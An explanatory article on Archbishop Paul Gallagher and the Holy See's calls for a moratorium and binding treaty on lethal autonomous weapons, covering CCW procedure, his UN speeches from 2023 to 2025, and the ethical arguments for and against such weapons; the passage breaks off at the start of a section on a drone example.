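# Archbishop Paul Gallagher and the Holy See's call to ban lethal autonomous weapons

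## Who is Archbishop Gallagher, and where are autonomous weapons negotiated?

Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher is Secretary for Relations with States and International Organizations of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. His role is roughly that of a foreign minister. At the United Nations, he has called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. He has also asked for a binding treaty that keeps life-and-death decisions under human control. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which the Holy See is a party.

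### The office and its holder

Gallagher runs the section of the Secretariat of State, the pope's own secretariat, that deals with civil governments. The other two sections handle the pope's daily business and look after the Holy See's diplomats. Under *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), the constitution with which Pope Francis reorganised the Church's central administration, Gallagher's section conducts diplomatic relations, works on agreements with states and represents the Holy See in intergovernmental organisations and conferences. It must also approve any statement on international affairs that another Vatican department wants to publish, so Vatican publications on a subject like autonomous weapons should in principle be consistent.

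Gallagher does not set that line alone. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State since 2013, directs the whole Secretariat. According to GCatholic's *Secretariat of State*, a directory of Church offices, he also presides over the council that advises Gallagher's section. Both men answer to the pope. In July 2022 an interviewer asked Gallagher whether he had spoken in the pope's name when he described Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine. Gallagher answered that he had spoken for the Holy See and that the pope had not corrected him so far.

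Gallagher was born in Liverpool in 1954. He became a priest in 1977 and, after a doctorate in canon law, entered the papal diplomatic service in 1984. He served in Tanzania, Uruguay and the Philippines, and from 1995 to 2000 he worked in the section he now heads, at the same time as Parolin. He then represented the Holy See at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. From 2004 he was nuncio, or papal ambassador, in Burundi, where attackers bombed his residence in 2008, and afterwards in Guatemala and Australia. Pope Francis appointed him to his present office on 8 November 2014. He has kept it under Leo XIV, and Catholic Culture still used the title for him on 5 December 2026 in *Archbishop Gallagher urges nations to rediscover courage to negotiate*.

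The Holy See also keeps permanent missions to the United Nations in New York and Geneva, each led by a "permanent observer", equivalent to an ambassador. Gallagher tends to appear at the larger occasions. In September 2026 he addressed the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, as The Catholic Herald reported in *Archbishop Gallagher marks 40 years since Chernobyl with call for nuclear disarmament*. Two weeks earlier, a chargé d'affaires, Mgr Robert Murphy, spoke for the New York mission on nuclear testing. In Geneva, the permanent observer in 2025 was Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, whom Independent Catholic News quoted that year on the landmine treaty. The CCW meets in Geneva, so the mission there handles the routine work on autonomous weapons, and many of the Holy See's more technical statements on LAWS are not Gallagher's words.

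### An observer in New York, a party in Geneva

The Holy See has been a permanent observer state at the United Nations since 6 April 1964 and has never been a member. The Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* reproduces the July 2004 General Assembly resolution that sets out what this status allows. The Holy See may take part in the general debate, the yearly round of speeches by heads of state and ministers. The United Nations record shows that Gallagher delivered its statement there in 2025. It may also reply to other speakers and circulate its papers as official documents. On ordinary agenda items, it speaks after the last member state on the list. It may not vote or put forward candidates.

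That last restriction matters because the Assembly decides by majority and has passed several resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The Holy See can argue for such a resolution but cannot vote for it.

The Holy See has the same legal standing in the CCW as every other party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons* records that it acceded on 22 July 1997 and that the treaty entered into force for it on 22 January 1998. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, kept by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists it among 128 parties. Its delegates speak with the other parties, before observers, and since the parties decide by consensus, an objection from the Holy See would in law carry as much weight as one from the United States. It has almost no army and no weapons programme to give up, and its formal equality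 gives it very little leverage over the states that build the weapons.

When it joined the CCW, the Holy See attached a declaration that reads like an early version of the present dispute. The parties had just tightened the convention's rules on landmines without banning them. The Holy See called the changes "insufficient and inadequate" and said it was joining partly to support a total ban on anti-personnel mines. It has also joined other disarmament treaties in its own name. Gallagher signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and deposited the ratification on 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature, according to *Holy See*, a country profile by ICAN, the main campaign for that treaty.

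### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

A weapon belongs in this debate if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that watches over the law of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", and negotiators also use the phrase. A person launches a LAWS or switches it on. Its sensors and software then compare what they detect with a stored description of a target, such as a radar signal, a heat signature or the outline of a vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon may not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

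A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, even if an autopilot does most of the flying, because autonomy in take-off or navigation does not make a weapon a LAWS. Its crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watch the video feed, pick the target and release the missile.

Software that only advises a commander also falls outside the definition. Such a program may sift surveillance data and propose a list of targets, but a person decides whether to attack and with what. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds still formally makes each decision, though it is fair to question how much judgment is involved. Some newer drones are also close to the border, because the operator selects a target on the screen and onboard guidance then completes the attack. The guidance keeps working if the enemy jams the radio link.

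Autonomous weapons are also hard to define because some weapons have performed both steps for decades. In automatic mode, ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without anyone pressing a button, and navies want to keep them. A broad definition would include these guns, while one limited to machines that operate with no human involvement at all might cover almost nothing that anyone intends to build. States have therefore argued over the wording for years. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a disarmament group's archive, lists a paper of "additional thoughts" on the critical functions that the chair of the talks circulated as late as September 2025.

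### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text contains general provisions. The restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which cover weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state can join the convention without accepting every protocol. According to UNODA, as of March 2025, 111 of the 128 parties had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 had accepted the one on explosive remnants. A CCW ban on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol, which would also bind only the states that accepted it.

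The parties meet every year, and roughly every five years they hold a review conference to examine the whole treaty and set the direction of future work. Between these meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed drafting on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of diplomats, military officers and government lawyers, who speak for their states, and any party may attend. The parties set up the group at the 2016 review conference, after three years of informal talks, and it first met in 2017.

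The parties set the group's mandate, which determines what it may do. In 2023 they told it to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument, and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Drafting "elements" falls well short of negotiating a treaty, and a government that wants no treaty can work on them for years without conceding that one should follow. Supporters of a ban therefore hoped that the Review Conference, which had the power to order negotiations, would do so. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the conference's preparatory committee that the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross president both saw it as the clearest available path to negotiations.

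The obstacle is the CCW's consensus rule. The parties normally decide questions of substance without a vote. The chair puts forward a proposal, asks whether anyone objects, and declares it adopted if nobody does. One objection blocks it, however large the majority in favour.

The same transcript shows that the rule affects even small matters. When the committee confirmed its rules of procedure, normally a formality, Russia agreed only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would keep to their specialities and make no accusations against states. Otherwise, its delegate said, the decision would be "null and void". The chair took note, saw no objection and moved on. A delegation can easily make such a threat, and everybody else has to plan around it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is openly pro-treaty, reports that in November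 Russia again objected, this time to the word "negotiate". The conference gave the experts a weaker mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Defenders of consensus have a serious argument: it keeps the states most able to build autonomous weapons in the negotiations, and a treaty without them would leave the most capable arsenals untouched. The drawback is that the least willing government determines how fast the talks move. States that lost patience have negotiated elsewhere before. The landmine ban that the Holy See wanted in 1997 came about that year in a separate treaty outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

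### The existing law and the terms of the debate

Autonomous weapons do not enter a legal vacuum. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs any attack, whatever the weapon. Its main source is the Geneva Conventions of 1949 with their Additional Protocols, to which the Holy See is also a party. Three of its duties come up constantly in the Geneva talks:

- Distinction: those who fight must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians.
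- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: they must take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

States disagree on whether these duties are enough for weapons that choose their own targets, and most of the other terms come from that disagreement.

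*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that a person understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013. It has wide appeal, partly because it doesn't specify how much involvement is enough. A strict reading requires a person to approve every target, while a looser one requires only that a commander set the type of target, the area and the duration of the weapon's operation, and be able to switch it off. The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion. Judging by titles in Reaching Critical Will's archive, others have looked for neutral wording. Eleven European states wrote about the "human element", and the chair's background paper uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines terms from both sides.

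The *two-tier approach* would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, the area they cover or how long they stay active. The argument is mostly about which weapons to ban. If the ban covers only weapons that could never comply with humanitarian law, it adds little, because using them is already unlawful. The Red Cross wants it to include every autonomous weapon aimed at people, which would be new law. States can therefore agree on two tiers and still disagree widely on substance. In 2025 the United States, Britain, Japan and eight other states submitted draft articles that contained both prohibitions and "other regulatory measures", but only "on the basis of" existing humanitarian law.

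A *legally binding instrument* is a treaty or protocol that states must follow once they join it. The alternative is a political declaration, which governments can endorse and later ignore without legal consequences. The United States launched a declaration of this kind on the military use of AI in 2023, and several dozen states have endorsed it.

A *moratorium* is a temporary halt to developing or using a weapon, usually while states work out the rules. A government can declare one by itself, without a treaty, for as long as it likes. The US Congress imposed a similar halt in 1992, when it stopped landmine exports for a year, and later extended it. The weakness of a moratorium is that a government can generally end it as freely as it began it.

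## What has Gallagher said, and what has he asked for?

Gallagher has asked governments to halt LAWS for now and to negotiate a binding treaty on them. He made both requests at the United Nations in New York, to the General Assembly in September 2023 and to the Security Council in September 2025. He also criticised the weapons at a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 2025. He discussed LAWS only briefly each time, and the wording of his requests changed between the two New York speeches. He did not call for a "ban" on LAWS in either of those speeches.

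### The General Assembly, September 2023

Gallagher spoke in the Assembly's general debate on 26 September 2023. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the General Debate of the High-Level Week* (2023) gives the full text of well over 2,000 words. Most of it concerns the loss of trust between states, nuclear weapons, religious persecution and a long list of conflicts. His argument and demands on LAWS take up about a hundred words, in a passage on artificial intelligence.

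Gallagher introduced the subject of LAWS by citing Pope Francis, who in January 2023 had warned against using digital tools in ways that discriminate against the weakest. Francis had also said it was unacceptable that "the decision about someone's life and future be entrusted to an algorithm". Gallagher said this held in all situations, including for LAWS. He added that only human beings can judge the ethical effect of their actions and assess their responsibility for them. He concluded that weapons needed "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight".

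He then told states to begin negotiations on a legally binding instrument "governing LAWS" and to observe "a moratorium on them pending the conclusion of negotiations". He set no deadline or venue for the negotiations. *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (Peltz, 2023), an Associated Press report, fairly described the request as a pause long enough to reach an agreement. By then states had discussed the weapons for nine years without starting to negotiate, so the pause might have been long.

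A treaty "governing" a weapon can still allow armies to use it. Gallagher also said that the use of LAWS should comply with international humanitarian law, which implies that some use might be lawful, though he may only have been restating existing law. Still, a government that wanted regulation but not prohibition could have accepted almost everything he said about the treaty, though not the moratorium.

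Gallagher also said that the Holy See supported an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence to enable "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes and the common good. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain very similar language, offering members access to peaceful science in return for giving up the weapons. Gallagher mentioned only the sharing of science. He brought up the organisation straight after LAWS, but did not give it power to inspect weapons or to enforce a treaty or the moratorium. He did not repeat the proposal in his 2025 speech to the Security Council or in his speech to the General Assembly that year.

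According to Peltz, these were among the most extensive remarks on AI made to the Assembly that year, although Britain's speech was mostly about AI.

### The Conference on Disarmament, February 2025

Gallagher returned to the subject on 26 February 2025 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva. It is separate from the CCW but also works by consensus, and it has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Gallagher told delegates that a stalemate had held the conference "hostage", according to *Archbishop Gallagher* (Lubov, 2025), a report for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. He spent most of the speech on nuclear weapons and military spending.

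On AI, Gallagher warned that people who fight by remote control have a weaker sense of the devastation they cause and of their responsibility for it, which makes them "cold and detached" about war. He also found LAWS ethically troubling because a machine lacks the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making". The same phrase appears in *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's document on AI from the previous month.

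The complaint about distance applies equally to remotely piloted drones, which are not LAWS because a person controls each strike. Gallagher still worried about how working through a screen affects the pilot's conscience. A treaty that kept a person in charge of every strike would not address that worry.

Lubov does not report that Gallagher asked for a moratorium or a treaty on LAWS in this speech, but her article is a news summary, so he may have done so.

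### The Security Council, September 2025

Gallagher made his most precise request on 25 September 2025, at an open Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had convened. Independent Catholic News' *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* (2025) reproduces the speech, which is only a few hundred words long and deals with LAWS in two sentences. He said that LAWS raised legal, security, humanitarian and ethical concerns because they lacked the human capacity for moral judgment, repeating a phrase he had used in February. The Holy See therefore "strongly supports", he said, an immediate moratorium on their "development or use" and a legally binding instrument to ensure that life-and-death decisions stay under meaningful human control.

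Gallagher's proposed moratorium had become tougher since 2023. He now wanted it immediately and no longer linked its end to the negotiations. He also said what it should cover. A halt to development would restrict governments much more than a halt to use, because it would apply to laboratories and test ranges. It would also be hard to check, since much of the relevant software can guide ordinary drones as well. Its effect would depend heavily on the definition of LAWS, which he did not give. A broad definition would also halt work on ships' automatic defence guns.

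The Holy See had made this request before Gallagher took it to a more powerful body. In August 2024, Archbishop Balestrero, its representative in Geneva, asked the expert group for an immediate moratorium on the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024).

Gallagher asked very little of the Security Council, though. He said it must "pay close attention" to scientific and technological progress and should recognise that some uses of technology are never acceptable. He did not ask it to impose the moratorium, although it can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. Perhaps he was being realistic, since the United States, Russia and China can each veto a Council resolution.

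In the same speech (Holy See Mission, 2025), he warned of a new arms race as states build AI into their military systems, including missile defences and equipment in space. He thought this would make war less predictable and miscalculation more likely. He was especially concerned about AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings of an attack and order a launch. He said it would add "new unknown risks" to a policy of deterrence that he already considered fragile and morally troubling. He made no specific request on this point, such as a pledge that only a person may order a launch.

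He repeated the warning about an arms race the next day at two meetings on nuclear weapons. One marked the International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons. He did not mention LAWS in that speech, which Independent Catholic News published in full in *Holy See at UN urges global efforts to end escalating threat* (2025). Capelli reported that he again expressed concern about AI at the other meeting, a conference on the nuclear test ban treaty.

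### The General Assembly, September 2025

On 29 September 2025, four days after his appearance in the Security Council, Gallagher gave the Holy See's speech in the general debate. It was far longer than his Security Council statement, but he did not mention LAWS.

He had several opportunities to raise autonomous weapons. In a section on disarmament, published in full by the Holy See Mission (2025), he spoke about military spending, which had reached $2.72 trillion in 2024, about states withdrawing from disarmament treaties, and at length about nuclear weapons. On humanitarian law, he said that soldiers remain fully responsible for violations and cannot use their orders as an excuse. That principle bears directly on weapons that choose their own targets, because it is unclear which soldier would answer for the choice. In a separate section on AI, he said that the technology "learns and makes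 choices autonomously" and must never replace human moral judgment. There he asked for ethical guidelines and regulation of AI in general.

The omission probably does not mean he had changed his mind. He had just made the case in a debate devoted to AI, and this speech also had to cover debt relief, migration, Haiti and the Balkans. But it was the Holy See's main address to the Assembly that year, and he had mentioned the weapons in the equivalent speech in 2023. He seems to treat LAWS as one concern among many, but he raised nuclear weapons in every one of these speeches.

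### Who spoke for the Holy See in 2026

In 2026 people other than Gallagher made the Holy See's main statements on LAWS. Monsignor Daniel Pacho, an under-secretary in Gallagher's section, spoke at the Conference on Disarmament in February, where Gallagher had spoken the year before. Pacho argued that moral judgment disappears when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, according to Vatican News' *Holy See: Outer space and AI must not be weaponized* (2026). He asked for a moratorium on both their development and use, in a statement that Crux covered in *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

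At the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna on 15 September 2026, Gallagher called for ethics and human control as AI spreads through the nuclear sector, according to Valledaostaglocal.it's *Le Saint-Siège appelle à une gouvernance éthique du nucléaire* (2026). The Catholic Herald's longer account of the speech includes passages on uranium mining, reactor safety and attacks on nuclear plants, but reports no remarks on autonomous weapons.

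Later that month his superior, Cardinal Parolin, addressed a high-level UN meeting on AI and human development, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*. Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, the permanent observer in New York, spoke at the yearly commemoration on nuclear weapons, which Gallagher had addressed in 2025. He warned that AI in nuclear systems leaves people less time to decide and adds new sources of error, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*.

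The most prominent appeal came from Pope Leo XIV, who on 30 October urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards banning LAWS (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). The Holy See then submitted a position paper to the Review Conference in November, asking for a moratorium, a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (InfoVaticana, 2026, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*).

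Gallagher may well have influenced some of these texts, since Pacho works under him in the section that conducts the Holy See's diplomacy. But crediting him personally with the whole campaign would be wrong.

### Does he want a ban?

The Holy See's mission in New York has explicitly asked for a prohibition. In a statement on protecting civilians in war on 22 May 2025, it supported a binding instrument "prohibiting" LAWS by 2026 (Holy See Mission, 2025). It used the same verb in another statement on 24 October, a month after Gallagher's Security Council speech (Holy See Mission, 2025).

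| Date | Speaker | Temporary halt | Treaty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2023 | Gallagher | A moratorium until negotiations conclude | "Governing" LAWS | None |
| 22 May 2025 | New York mission | None requested | "Prohibiting" LAWS | 2026 |
| 25 September 2025 | Gallagher | An immediate moratorium on development or use | "To ensure" meaningful human control of life-and-death decisions | None |
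| 24 October 2025 | New York mission | States must not develop or employ LAWS in the meantime | "Prohibiting" LAWS | 2026 |

The difference could matter a good deal for a weapon such as a drone that circles over a set area for an hour and dives on any enemy radar it detects. Israel has sold a drone of roughly this kind, the Harpy, for decades. A treaty that prohibited all LAWS would outlaw it, because it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A treaty that required meaningful human control would allow it if a commander's choice of area, time and type of target counted as control, but not if a person had to approve each strike. Gallagher has not said which reading he prefers.

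However, Gallagher's position and the Holy See Mission's are closer than their wording suggests. The mission took its call for a prohibition from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who proposed banning only some LAWS. In 2024 the mission quoted his formula in full, calling for a treaty to prohibit those systems "that function without human control or oversight". Banning weapons that lack human control is nearly the same as requiring human control over weapons. Gallagher and the mission probably want the same treaty and describe it differently, since they speak for the same small diplomatic service.

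Even so, the choice of verb is notable because the Holy See distinguishes between regulating a weapon and banning it, as its complaint about the landmine rules in 1997 showed. Gallagher signed the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, and in his General Assembly speech of September 2025 he renewed the Holy See's call for an "international ban" on surrogate motherhood. He is evidently willing to ask for bans, but he used other words in his two New York speeches on LAWS.

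Gallagher came closest to calling for a ban at the end of his Security Council speech. He said that some applications of technology cross "inviolable boundaries that must never be breached", and gave the example of technology that replaces human judgment about life and death. A moratorium is temporary, so it fits neither the word "never" nor his reason for objecting to these weapons. He objects that a machine has no moral judgment, and better sensors would not change that, though they might satisfy someone who objects only that autonomous weapons hit the wrong people. His argument therefore leads to a permanent prohibition of machines that decide to kill. "Ban" is a reasonable word for the Holy See's policy, although it goes a step further than the treaty Gallagher has asked governments to negotiate.

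## Why does the Holy See say a machine must not decide to kill?

Gallagher's objection that a machine has no moral judgment is one step in a longer argument. Two popes, several Vatican departments and the Holy See's diplomats in Geneva have supplied its parts since 2013, usually a sentence or two at a time. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing a person requires moral judgment, which is more than calculation. Pope Leo XIV wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), his first encyclical, or teaching letter to the Church, that such judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. PCH24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), a Polish news report, quotes the passage.
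2. Only a person can make that judgment and answer for it. This comes from the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI by its departments for doctrine and culture. Paragraph 100 objects to LAWS because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and paragraph 111 adds that only the human person can be morally responsible.
3. Nobody may hand a decision that needs judgment and responsibility to something incapable of both. The Vatican's authors mostly take this for granted, though in paragraph 111 they quote the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy" to shift responsibility from man to machine.
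4. So nobody may leave a decision to kill to a machine. In the Vatican's text of his address to the G7 summit in June 2024, Pope Francis put it this way: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Leo repeated the prohibition in his encyclical and extended it to all irreversible decisions.

### Choosing and deciding

Francis explained the first premise most fully at the G7, where, according to Independent Catholic News (ICN), he distinguished between choosing and deciding. A machine makes "algorithmic choices" by picking among several possibilities using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which takes wisdom, or what the Greeks called *phronesis*, good judgment about what to do in a particular case.

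Suppose a drone's software compares a heat signature with a stored profile, finds a 93% match and fires because its threshold is 90%. In Francis's terms, it has made a choice. A soldier who sees the same figure can ask whether the match is reason enough to fire. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described having in his sights an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man still met the criteria for a lawful target, but Orwell didn't shoot because he had come to see him as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

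Francis also gave an example from the courts, where some judges consult software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. He said that the program sorts people into categories by their past, but that a person can always surprise us. The same worry applies to any weapon that identifies its targets by category.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise, which the Holy See hardly defends. People already trust their lives to machines that have no judgment, such as autopilots and pacemakers, and the Holy See doesn't object. The premise must therefore be about killing in particular, where someone intends a death and owes the victim a reason for it. That reading at least fits the Holy See's support for a ban on landmines, which also kill without judgment.

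### From moral judgment to the law of war

The Holy See applied the argument to humanitarian law in a working paper it submitted in Geneva in November 2026. According to InfoVaticana, it argued that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that are "unique and irreplaceable". The Catholic Review, an American newspaper, quotes an earlier statement in which the Geneva mission said that the law depends on "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment". Prudence is the usual Catholic name for *phronesis*, so the mission was applying Francis's distinction to the law.

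The claim is most plausible for proportionality, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The value of destroying a bridge depends on the plan for the whole battle, which may change by the hour. Distinction is partly recognition, and software can learn to tell a tank from a tractor. It is harder to tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, or whether someone stumbling forward is trying to surrender.

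Even if only a human can judge proportionality, a commander could make that judgment before launching the weapon. That would be enough as long as the situation stayed roughly as he had assessed it.

### War itself, and the arguments from consequences

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo also questions the Church's traditional theory of when war is justified. Craig Douglas Albert's *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026) quotes the sentence in which Leo calls the theory "now outdated" but leaves intact the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". The Holy See's argument needs this exception because it assumes that a person may sometimes rightly decide to kill. If all killing in war were wrong, it would make little sense to insist that a human being decide on it. InfoVaticana notes that the working paper does not dispute the lawfulness of armed defence.

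Leo and the Holy See's diplomats also object to the consequences of autonomous weapons. They often raise these objections in the same paragraph as their argument of principle, but the objections depend on evidence in a way that the argument does not.

One reason is that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. *Antiqua et nova* argues in paragraph 99 that they make war "more viable" and so undermine the rule that it must be a last resort. Leo makes a similar point in the encyclical, adding that AI turns defence into threat prediction and reduces victims to data. The claim about starting wars is plausible, because a government that risks no soldiers has less to explain to its voters. But cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones also spare the attacker's soldiers. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, said in a 2013 statement that drones and autonomous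 weapons had much the same humanitarian implications.

The risk of uncontrolled escalation is more specific to autonomy. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the working paper's warning about "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions". Two armies might each program border drones to return fire. One false detection could then start an exchange that neither side's officers had ordered or had time to stop. Automated trading caused something similar on the US stock market in May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The danger exists even if the drones shoot only at each other, where the argument of principle hardly applies.

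The loss of accountability is part of both kinds of argument. If commanders don't expect anyone to be punished for an unlawful strike, they will probably take less care, though better record-keeping might prevent this. The Holy See also holds that a machine could never answer for a death, however good the records. The Catholic Herald (2025) quotes Archbishop Balestrero, Tomasi's third successor in Geneva, as saying that autonomous weapons can never be "morally responsible entities".

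### Might a machine obey the law better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot does not fear for its life, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target, and that it has no anger or desire for revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned strike against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He expected such robots to be imperfect but to behave better than people, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

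Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) reproduces two replies that Tomasi gave in Geneva in May 2014. He said that autonomous weapons have "a huge deficit" that obeying humanitarian law would not be enough to correct, and that they could not obey it anyway because they inherently lack the necessary human qualities.

Only the first reply really answers Arkin's point. The second depends partly on what machines can do, and AI has improved so much since 2014 that it would be rash to base a permanent ban on a list of things software cannot recognise. The Holy See could respond that virtues belong to the one who acts, so a machine that always reached the prudent officer's conclusion would still have no prudence. But if the Holy See argues this way, it can no longer say that the machine would break the law more often.

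The first reply, the argument of principle, would forbid an autonomous weapon even if trials showed that it killed half as many civilians as infantry did in the same kind of fight, and more civilians would die as a result. Francis did not discuss that trade-off at the G7, and *Antiqua et nova* does not discuss it in its section on war. A Catholic defender would probably compare using such a weapon to torture, which the Church rejects even if it would save lives. That comparison is only convincing if delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself, which Arkin's supporters doubt.

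An army could still get some of the benefits Arkin describes without breaking the prohibition, because the Holy See's objection to a machine deciding to kill does not cover a machine that prevents a killing. Software like the ethical governor could be built into a soldier's rifle or a pilot's console to block an unlawful shot. It would not help a soldier who is killed because he hesitates, whereas a robot could wait without risking a soldier's life.

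### Is anyone left to blame?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death. He thought nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because the programmer can't foresee what it will do, the commander can't control it, and the machine can't suffer punishment.

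Many philosophers think he ruled out human responsibility too quickly. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and commanders share responsibility, as they do for other complex weapons. An officer who sends a drone into a village, knowing that it confuses farmers with fighters, has done wrong and may have committed a crime. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that responsibility is not the crucial question. They asked whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, particularly to civilians, and concluded that some could.

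The Holy See's own second premise supports these critics' argument. If a machine cannot make decisions, the officer who launched it made the only decision and delegated nothing. The Holy See expresses the same idea in its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, where it says that LAWS can never be morally responsible subjects.

I think the best answer would be to separate blame after a strike from judgment before it. A court may well find an officer to punish. But if he decided only to launch the weapon, nobody considered whether the person it killed should die. The Holy See can object to that even if Sparrow is wrong about responsibility.

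### Is dignity the right word?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in a 2016 essay that the objection from dignity is not specific to autonomous weapons, because someone killed by a piloted bomber is no better off than someone killed by a robot. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who is far more sympathetic to a ban, reviewed the dignity arguments in 2019 and advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on those arguments alone.

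Birnbacher's point is strong if dignity concerns only what happens to the victim, but the Holy See uses the word more broadly. When Francis told the G7 that human dignity depends on proper control over AI, he was talking about people who lose the power to decide about their own lives. Berdyaev's remark concerns the dignity of the person who gives responsibility away. On this view, an officer who leaves a killing to software degrades himself as well as his victim.

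The argument does not have to be religious. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects that the human who authorises a machine to kill never has to "look the killing in the eye". But a gunner who fires at map coordinates doesn't have to either, so Birnbacher could fairly ask why artillery is acceptable.

Diego Mauri, an Italian legal scholar, used the Martens clause to examine the Holy See's position in a 2020 study. Where no treaty rule protects people, this provision of humanitarian law protects them through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Holy See appealed to the same idea in a 2024 statement to the Geneva expert group, describing a growing "conscience publique" about weapons that use AI. Governments can accept the clause without accepting Catholic teaching about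 the soul, but lawyers disagree about whether it can outlaw a weapon by itself.

### What about a country under attack?

A country fighting a stronger invader may have too few soldiers to approve every strike, and the enemy may jam the radio links to its drones. If it refuses to use autonomous weapons while the invader uses them, its own people suffer as a result.

Albert comes closest to this objection among the Catholic writers. He receives the encyclical with "deep reverence" but does not accept that just war theory is outdated. He argues that democracies must be ready to use AI in war, with much stronger guardrails than they have now, to protect the human dignity that Leo defends. Military AI includes much more than LAWS, so a reader could accept most of his case and still want a person to make each decision to kill. An essay from Word on Fire, an American Catholic media organisation,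 supports the Vatican's general view but suggests that a partial ban, depending on the context, might be enough.

Other Catholic commentators agree with the Holy See. In *Machines must never decide over life and death*, Elmar Nass (2026) argues that something without a conscience or any understanding of human dignity should never have the power to kill.

The Holy See can reply that a right to self-defence is not a right to every means of defence. Humanitarian law already forbids a country to use poison gas, even if it is losing. The reply is consistent, but the countries in the greatest danger would have to give up the most. The reply is easier to accept for missile defences, since a gun that shoots down an incoming missile normally kills nobody.

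### One drone, three sets of instructions

Imagine an army that is defending a river crossing with a small armed drone. It could use the drone in three ways.

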